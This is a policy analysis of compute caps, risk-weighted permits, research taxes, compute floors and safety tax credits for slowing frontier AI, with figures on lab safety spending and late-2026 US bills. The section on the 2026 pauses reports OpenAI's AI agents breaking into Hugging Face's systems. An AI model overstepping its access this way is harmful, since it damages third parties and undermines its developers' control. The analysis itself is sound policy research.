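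Even the individual estimates are imprecise. The figure for running open models is based on how quickly their prices fell for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year, so three is near the middle and six is near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues put models from different years on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work had, though their results were broadly consistent with it.

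The highest figure comes from the title of a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which says that catch-up progress "might actually be 60× per year". Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what a model has already done. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know what is possible and can train on the leader's output. The catch-up rate matters to a government worried about many developers reaching today's capabilities, but it would be the wrong rate for a cap meant only to hold back the leader.

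The lowest figure comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Efficiency rose by a factor of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023, and the study attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving a factor of only 2.6 over 11 years for everything else. Developers would therefore lose much of the benefit of these scale-dependent changes under a strict cap on the size of training runs, but little under a loose one. The rate at which a cap has to fall thus depends partly on how low it already is, and a regulator can't simply take the rate from a period of rapid growth.

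Regulators would also have trouble getting current figures. In November 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covers how much AI speeds up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but regulators would need that same information to set a moving cap.

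### Whether better algorithms need compute

A cap on compute might slow the efficiency gains that would otherwise undermine it. Researchers test new methods by training models, which may take a lot of compute.

Peter Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), estimated how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year. But half of the 36 would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

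However, the share of innovations doesn't measure the share of progress, because the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new architecture. The retraining study suggests that a few scale-dependent changes produced most of the gains. Hindsight also exaggerates how much the small experiments established on their own. Researchers try many ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones, so some of the 18 low-compute innovations may have become standard only because a laboratory later tested them at scale.

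In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu examined whether researchers can replace compute, using data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model produced opposite results. In the basic version, compute and researchers are substitutes, so a laboratory that loses chips can compensate by hiring or by using AI that does researchers' work. In the other version, where useful experiments have to be close in size to the best current models, the two are complements, and extra researchers add little without more chips.

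The two versions have very different implications for a cap, and four laboratories are too few to show which is right. A cap would also complicate the second version. If it kept the best models from growing, experiments of nearly the same size would stop needing more compute, so a fixed supply of chips would support more of them than it does during a race to build bigger models.

Tadepalli uses a model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if compute and the number of human researchers were fixed. In the model, AI can do some research tasks and humans have to do the rest. Progress can raise AI's capability, meaning the share of tasks it can do, or its efficiency, meaning how much work it does per unit of compute. Acceleration continues only if both improve fast enough.

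A shortage of humans limits how much efficiency gains alone can increase research. With Tadepalli's main value for how easily one task can replace another, if AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI workers raises total research to only about six times what the humans could do alone. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, AI workers become scarce because a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks.

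The test for efficiency compares its growth rate with the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is the ratio of the two, then

*r* = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Both rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means growth of about 2.5 times a year. The 0.86 reflects staff growth at frontier laboratories. A ratio of 1.07 means that each doubling of all past research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is just enough to supply the next doubling. If the ratio were 0.8, each doubling would make AI only about 1.7 times as efficient, and progress would gradually slow. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is the tighter constraint.

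When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli notes that this isn't a 49% probability of runaway progress, because the inputs are rough and come from different periods. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than the other five inputs combined.

The amount of compute doesn't appear in either condition, so a lower cap in this model delays acceleration without preventing it. If a cap halved the compute available to AI researchers, about nine months of efficiency growth at the pooled historical rate would make up for the loss. But Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a cap could do much more than delay progress, so the model doesn't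 show that a cap would fail.

Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to slow AI should focus on efficiency, because under the main estimate, lowering the efficiency ratio by about 6% would be enough to prevent sustained acceleration. No obvious policy instrument lowers the ratio directly. A compute cap would leave fewer chips for efficiency experiments but make successful ones more valuable, and the theory of induced innovation does not settle which effect is larger.

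Better measurements may help. Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues also separate capability from efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), but they try to measure directly how progress responds to its inputs. Their method needs fewer assumptions about how research works, but it can make less use of historical data. An experiment inside a laboratory would be more informative than either approach. The laboratory could give otherwise similar teams different amounts of compute and compare how much their methods improved.

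### What laboratories spend on safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute in July 2023. As Gan notes, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge was for a fixed amount, although people often remember it as a fifth of the company's compute. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time, set aside 20 and then doubled its total every year, those 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

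In May 2024, less than a year after OpenAI formed the team, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, which dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to 20%. The departures and the end of the team are well established, but the size of the shortfall is less certain because *Fortune* relied on unnamed sources and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it provided.

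Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are more detailed but largely inconclusive. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research but acknowledged that such research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. According to Gan, the company estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety, but it based this estimate on best-effort labels.

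Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A 6% share for safety research would be about $360 million. A year earlier, Anthropic spent about $1.2 billion on the same uses. Even if the safety share had halved since then, from 12% to 6%, safety research would still have about two and a half times as much money for compute. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether safety research needs a certain share of a laboratory's compute or a certain absolute amount, and the simulations differed on this question.

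Compute is also an incomplete measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Publications are another rough measure. *how much of ai labs research is safety* used a language model to sort laboratories' publications by title and found that the safety share at Anthropic had fallen steadily. The author acknowledges that the company may simply be publishing more about its products. A laboratory could also do safety research without publishing it.

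OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% are shares of different totals, so they cannot be combined into a trend. Neither company has published figures over time that would show whether safety research gains or loses when compute becomes scarcer.

### What the 2026 pauses freed

A pause in training is a small natural experiment. Chips and engineers become available, and the laboratory has to decide where to send them.

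OpenAI held back training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI described the pause in a September blog post. OpenAI said that for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for release, and that it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The break-in is better supported than the pause, which rests on OpenAI's account, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits.

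Common Dreams quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company's public filing in October also disclosed a delay in training a powerful model over security concerns, which may be the same delay. The filing deserves more weight than a social media post because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors, but it is still the company's own statement.

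Neither Amodei's announcement nor the reported disclosure in the filing includes the number of chips or people moved to safety work. The stated purpose suggests that some staff moved, but alignment researchers may not have received more compute, since improving security might mean protecting a model from theft or securing the systems that AI agents use.

Anthropic also had profitable alternative uses for the spare chips. It had more demand than it could serve, so it could have used them for paying customers, or it could have run capability experiments that didn't involve the delayed run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own and that its core business plan is to have AI improve itself. If that reading is right, capability researchers would have had a strong claim on any compute freed by a pretraining delay.

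A delayed training run produces a stronger model, which partly makes up for the lost time, provided that the laboratory's efficiency research continues during the delay. If efficiency triples each year, a six-week delay gives the same run about 14% more effective compute. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the gain is about 23%.

Anthropic has said that it would expect its compute figures to shift if laboratories coordinated on slowing down. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company plans to publish its measurements regularly, so outsiders may eventually be able to compare the weeks before, during and after a delay. To show whether a pause helped safety research, Anthropic would have to publish the number of chip-hours that safety research used, because safety's share of research compute can rise even when safety research gets no extra compute.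 Suppose the imaginary laboratory, with 50 units for capability research and 5 for safety, pauses a capability training run that uses 10 units and gives them all to customers. Safety's share of research compute rises from 9% to 11%, but the safety team still has 5 units.

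## Proposed laws and schemes, and whether they could be enforced

Proposals to tax or limit AI compute differ in what they charge for, who pays, and what a laboratory gains by doing more safety research. Under several of them, a laboratory gains nothing from the additional research.

### Permits that cost less for safer developers

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes tradable permits for the compute used in "high-stakes" training runs. A regulator would decide which runs count, partly by their size, and cap the total compute available for them. Independent evaluations would determine each developer's risk multiplier, so developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute.

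Suppose the imaginary laboratory uses its 50 units of capability compute for such runs, and a permit costs 0.25. With a multiplier of 1.2, it needs 60 permits, which cost 15. It then improves its security and its safeguards against misuse, and a new evaluation lowers the multiplier to 0.8, so it needs only 40 permits, which cost 10. The lower multiplier saves it 5, as much as its whole budget for safety compute. An ordinary compute tax or quota would not reward these improvements in this way. If a tighter cap raised the permit price to 0.50, the saving would rise to 10, so tightening the cap also strengthens the reward for safety.

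However, better ratings also loosen the cap. If two such laboratories share 120 permits, they can use 100 units of compute at a multiplier of 1.2 and 150 units at a multiplier of 0.8. Total risk stays the same if their models really have become a third less dangerous per unit, but it rises by half if the laboratories have only learned to pass the evaluations. The scheme therefore depends heavily on how accurately the evaluations measure danger.

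Christoph would use random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. A laboratory that hides 10 units of compute at a multiplier of 1.2 saves 12 permits, worth 3 in total. If audits catch one such case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 30 to deter this, and more if the laboratory expects the hidden run to put it ahead of its rivals.

Developers could also split a large run into pieces that fall below the threshold, as Christoph acknowledges. The threshold would go out of date as algorithms improve, so the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using training compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

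The article's main evidence is the European carbon market, where emissions have fallen by roughly 47%. The market probably didn't cause all of that fall. Colmer, Martin and colleagues credited the carbon price with a 14% to 16% cut in French manufacturers' emissions.

Permits work differently in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments auction permits for scarce automation capacity and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. The auction Buteau describes gives safer developers no discount, so the permits themselves don't reward safety research.

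Plan A would also require developers to publish their AI research. This would make the race less intense, because a laboratory couldn't win with a breakthrough that everyone could read. But publication could undermine a limit on compute, because every laboratory could immediately use any new method of getting more from a chip.

A commenter on *AI 2040* proposes punishing researchers who spread new methods, pointing out that the discovery behind today's language models came from work that Google gave away. The reply is that limits on researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, and that Plan A already includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter proposes letting algorithms improve but heavily restricting the supply of compute, guessing that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

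### A cap and a rising tax on research compute

Another proposal covers the compute that companies use for their own research and development. It combines a hard cap on the total with a tax below the cap, whose rate rises with the amount a company uses. A separate cap on the size of each training run is a backup in case companies evade these rules. The hard limits address dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a misaligned model, while the tax addresses harms that grow gradually, in line with the theory of hybrid policies.

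Under a hypothetical schedule, the first 20 units of research compute are free of tax, the next 20 are taxed at 0.25 each, and further units are taxed at 0.50 each, up to a cap of 60. The imaginary laboratory, which uses 55 units for research, would owe 12.5, and a laboratory that uses 20 would owe nothing. The research tax gives a large laboratory a reason to move chips from research to serving customers, whereas the token tax in the earlier example increased the share of compute that went to capability research.

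Unless the law exempted safety research, each extra unit of it would cost the large laboratory 1.50. At the cap, the laboratory could add a unit of safety research only by giving up a unit of capability research. The progressive rates would also encourage companies to split up. If the laboratory became two companies with 27.5 units each, their combined tax bill would fall from 12.5 to 3.75. To prevent this, tax officials would have to treat companies under common control as one.

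The same proposal includes a tax on the use of very capable models, meant to slow job losses. This tax would instead encourage research, because it makes serving customers more expensive by comparison.

### Compute floors enforced by publication

The AI Futures Project proposes that frontier companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Of its 100 units of compute, the imaginary laboratory would have to cut capability research from 50 to 5, while raising safety research from 5 to 25 and service to customers from 45 to 70. It would lose most of its capability research but keep the revenue from the extra customers. The rule doesn't reward safety research beyond the 25% minimum.

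The project's rule relies on publication instead of a legal definition of safety research. According to the project, a regulator would struggle to apply such a definition, partly because the company knows far more about its research than the regulator does. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor.

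That deterrent is weaker than it sounds, because the company has to use the compute for something it can publish. Suppose a capability experiment is worth 3 to the company if the result stays secret and 0.5 if it is published, while a safety experiment is worth 0.2. Publication lets outsiders see the company's choice and reduces its gain, but if both experiments use the same amount of compute, the company still prefers the capability experiment.

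The main drawback is that published safety work may be less useful. Suppose a safety team wants to test a monitoring method on a model trained with the company's newest algorithm. Publishing the code would reveal the algorithm to rivals, so the company might allow the test only on an older model, and the result might not apply to the new one. The project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors for further exceptions. Auditors would still require companies to publish any capability progress.

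Each exception makes the safety work more relevant but gives auditors more to judge. The project therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies used it all for capability research, and raising it once the rules work. Companies could also donate compute to safety nonprofits. The project considers a floor for unpublished safety work a competitive alternative. Auditors would check the work and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

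The customer floor also has loopholes. A laboratory could sell service to another company, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The project would ban laboratories from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers type. Engineers could still find ways to run models with less compute.

### Tax credits, penalties and token taxes

A government could reward safety research without restraining anything else. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 *SMU Law Review* article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier version, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, includes escalating tax penalties for developers that don't comply.

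In the earlier example, the laboratory didn't buy another unit of safety compute because it cost 1 and saved the laboratory only 0.8. A 25% credit lowers the cost to 0.75, so the laboratory would buy it. But the laboratory would also claim the credit on the 5 units it already uses. If safety research grew from 5 units to 8, the government would therefore pay 2 for 3 extra units, which is cheap if each unit averts harm worth 6.

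The credit doesn't make capability research unprofitable. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel present this as an advantage, because American politicians resist rules that might help China, but it is the credit's main weakness for a government that wants to slow AI.

Companies also relabel other expenses as research to qualify for research incentives. When China cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of reported research spending. Telling safety research from capability research is probably harder than telling research from office costs.

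*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. The tax would be a percentage of what a company bills for tokens, and it would exempt sales to businesses that use AI to make something else.

They rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computing operations. That is plausible because a token tax doesn't fall on research, but this also means it doesn't reward safety research. They also expect a token tax to encourage companies to divide text into fewer tokens. A fixed charge per token would do this, but a percentage of the bill would not, because a company that sold half as many tokens at twice the price would owe the same tax.

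### What the revenue pays for

The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. For the imaginary laboratory, how the revenue is spent matters more than the tax itself. A tax of 0.25 on all compute cuts safety research by a fifth, from 5 units to 4, and raises 20 in revenue. If the government spends that revenue on untaxed safety compute, total safety research rises to 24 units, almost five times the amount without the tax.

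Even a small tax of 0.05 would lower capability research by about 5% and raise nearly 4.8, enough to almost double safety compute. At Anthropic's level of spending in the first half of 2026, this tax would have raised about $430 million in six months, more than the roughly $360 million that the earlier estimate implies for the company's safety compute.

However, the government's purchases would return total compute to 100 units, so the tax would not reduce the load on the electricity grid. Money also can't quickly produce experienced researchers or give outsiders access to a company's newest models. Laboratories might do less safety research of their own once the government paid for it.

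Spending on safety would compete with other uses of the revenue. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect a growing share of income to go to the owners of compute and robots as AI replaces labour. They favour sharing ownership of that capital, or taxing it to pay everyone a basic income. Plan A's dividend has a similar aim, while Christoph would spend permit revenue on audits, evaluations and safety-related public goods in countries that lack them.

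Funding audits takes much less money than paying a dividend. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A 0.5% charge on Anthropic's compute spending alone, at its early 2026 level, would have raised about $89 million a year.

The table compares the proposals before any revenue is spent.

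| Proposal | What it charges for or limits | Who pays | What a developer gains from more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted permits | Compute for high-stakes training | Developers that buy permits | Needs fewer permits |
| Plan A's permits | New compute and robots | Winning bidders | No discount on permits |
| Research cap and tax | Compute for a company's own research | Mostly the largest laboratories | Nothing, unless safety is exempt |
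| Compute floors | Shares for customers and published safety work | Laboratories, through lost capability research | Nothing beyond meeting the floor |
| Credits and penalties | Unsafe development | Taxpayers and penalised developers | A lower tax bill |
| Token tax | AI output sold to final users | AI companies and their customers | Nothing |

### What an auditor would have to check

A regulator can rely heavily on chip counts to enforce a limit on total compute, but to enforce a floor, an exemption or a risk multiplier, it also needs to know what the chips were used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies log all their computing work, recording the chip-hours and details such as the type of work, the model and the data. Companies would publish how much compute went to capability research and how much to everything else. In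 one example, capability research takes 66% of compute without any limit and 20% with one.

They concede that basic logs wouldn't be enough, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat, but argue that with extra measures auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, which leave only 5% for capability research, the same error would let a laboratory more than double that share. Very tight limits therefore need much more accurate audits than moderate limits do.

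Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the number of tokens that AI companies report. If a check of the output failed, the cloud company would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside. However, some AI companies own their data centres. The proposal would apply the same duties to them, so they would be checking their own tax returns.

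Outside auditors also have conflicts of interest if the companies choose and pay them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company can't pick the most lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

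Six outside researchers from METR have had access similar to that of employees to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories haven't fully delivered the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also argues that a determined company could game its risk reports.

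The AI Futures Project regards a ceiling on assessed risk as the best policy if assessors do their job well. But a hostile or corrupt government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessments were biased. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but it is easier to prove that someone has falsified them.

### Movement abroad

A tax on chips in American data centres might mainly move work to other countries. If the tax is 0.25 per unit of compute and renting chips abroad costs 0.10 more per unit than renting them at home, a laboratory saves 0.15 on every unit it moves. A law could prevent this by covering a company's compute worldwide, or by applying to every company that sells AI to Americans. The token tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues works somewhat like this, because it would apply where customers use the model, not where the chips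 are. They list models that customers run on their own computers as an unsolved problem.

None of these measures would stop a foreign developer from continuing while American laboratories slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer than that, a year, to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and use American methods, and would have less to copy. The project also thinks that better security during a slowdown could increase the American lead, because laboratories can't currently protect their models from theft by a foreign state.

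That argument supports a temporary slowdown. If China were about to take the lead, the project would let American companies speed up again. The one-year estimate is also uncertain, and an American tax would do little to slow a developer that had its own chips and methods.

An international agreement could last longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades, although it acknowledges that governments won't adopt the treaty soon. Such an agreement would need better verification than a national law, because governments can hide more than companies can. The AI Futures Project warns that if a long agreement collapsed, large amounts of compute could become available for capability research.

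Domestic tax credits avoid most of these problems, since no company moves abroad to escape a subsidy, but they don't slow anyone down.

### Market power and the advantage of incumbents

With only about five frontier laboratories, one could buy up permits to hold back its rivals. Suppose two laboratories would each buy 80 permits at 0.25, and one buys 20 extra permits that it never uses. The extra permits cost it 5, or more if its bids raise the price, and leave its rival with only 60. If all the compute goes to capability research and performance rises with the square root of compute, the hoarder's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 54%. At a cost of 5, hoarding is worthwhile for any laboratory that values the prize at more than about 140.

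Misiolek and Elder (1989) called this exclusionary manipulation in their work on pollution permits. A regulator could limit how many permits a company holds, as California's carbon market does, and cancel those that a company doesn't use in time. Christoph says that trading will move compute to its highest-value uses, but doesn't list market power among the design problems. Plan A's publication rule might help, because a laboratory gains less from keeping compute from its rivals if it has to share its discoveries.

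Compute floors set the same percentages for every frontier company, and the AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that a government can't aim them at one company. But the customer floor would be much harder on a newcomer. Suppose a start-up has 100 units of compute and customers who want only 10. To comply, it could use no more than about 14 units, including 0.7 for capability research. It would have to leave the rest idle, donate it to safety nonprofits or attract more customers with very low prices. Exempting companies below a certain size would solve this problem, though a large company might then try to do its research through small ones.

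Tax credits can also favour incumbents, since a start-up with no profits gains nothing this year from a credit that only reduces taxes on profits. The progressive research tax does the most for small laboratories, provided that large ones can't split up to avoid it.

### Doubts about slowing down

The Institute for Progress is not convinced that any of this is needed yet. It assessed a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The institute finds good evidence that companies are automating more of this research, but less evidence about how much automation will speed up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend after its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

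The institute also calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and warns that slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. If the government acts, the institute wants it to set thresholds for research that is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift compute and staff toward serving customers, safety research or defences against misuse.

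That resembles the AI Futures Project's floors, but without the percentages, so the two groups disagree more about when to act than about where the compute should go. A general compute tax would do badly on the institute's criteria, which include not slowing the spread of existing AI and keeping costs low if the risks turn out to be small.

For now the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures, which Fist, Khan and colleagues describe in more detail in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They include more transparency about automated research, better defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and tighter export controls. The institute also wants government and industry to develop verification technology and build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify. Any serious quota or floor would benefit from that technology, so these measures make sense even to someone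 who wants stronger limits. But if policymakers wait and research accelerates quickly, thresholds and enforcement might not be ready, and the institute itself asks how long policymakers have to decide.

### Bills and company proposals in late 2026

The AI Futures Project says that the US government could start requiring companies to slow down today with little preparation, though some measures may need approval from Congress. A reader of the project's blog objects that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or caps on capability. An agency that tried to impose floors under a general law would probably face a long court case.

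*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for a law covering frontier developers: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a rule linking progress to safety. Amodei still opposes a pause. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A regulator could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but the essay doesn't propose specific values.

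A rule that let laboratories pass a capability threshold only by improving their safety would reward safety research directly. It would also hold back a laboratory that reached the same capability with less compute, which a fixed compute cap wouldn't do. But the regulator would have to measure both capability and safety. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet do this reliably for individual models, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval.

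The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. This would slow development proportionally more when progress is fast. The wait would add at most a third to a half to a generation that takes 180 days, but if AI shortened a generation to 30 days, a 60-day wait could triple it. Safety work would be exempt, which gives companies another reason to relabel capability research as safety work.

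InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to test a wait of only 14 days, and that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence on the same day that Amodei's essay appeared.

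The table sorts the main American proposals by the kind of instrument.

| Proposal | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden's tax on data-centre services | Price | Discussion draft on 26 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Quantity: a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development | Introduced in September |
| Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills | Quantity: limits on technology exports | Amodei was urging Congress to pass them on 30 November |
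| FRONTIER Act | Neither: reports on risks and incidents | Introduced in July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Neither: incident reports | Introduced in June |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Neither: voluntary controls and audits | Signed in September |
| Amodei's principles | Limits on capability and speed, with no compute price or quota | Outline for a law |
| OpenAI's proposal | Flexible limits on capability | Company statement |

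None of these proposals creates a compute quota or a tax to fund safety research. The ban sets the strictest limit, but its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would have to define superintelligence in terms a regulator could test.

Anthropic's lobbying also differs from Amodei's essay. In a social media post quoted by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the company had backed only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's main ideas. The bill, an October draft written by industry, would have overridden some state AI laws and allowed the government to block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

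Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Punto Informatico expects the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, to be more likely to pass an AI law, but President Trump could veto it. He has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up.
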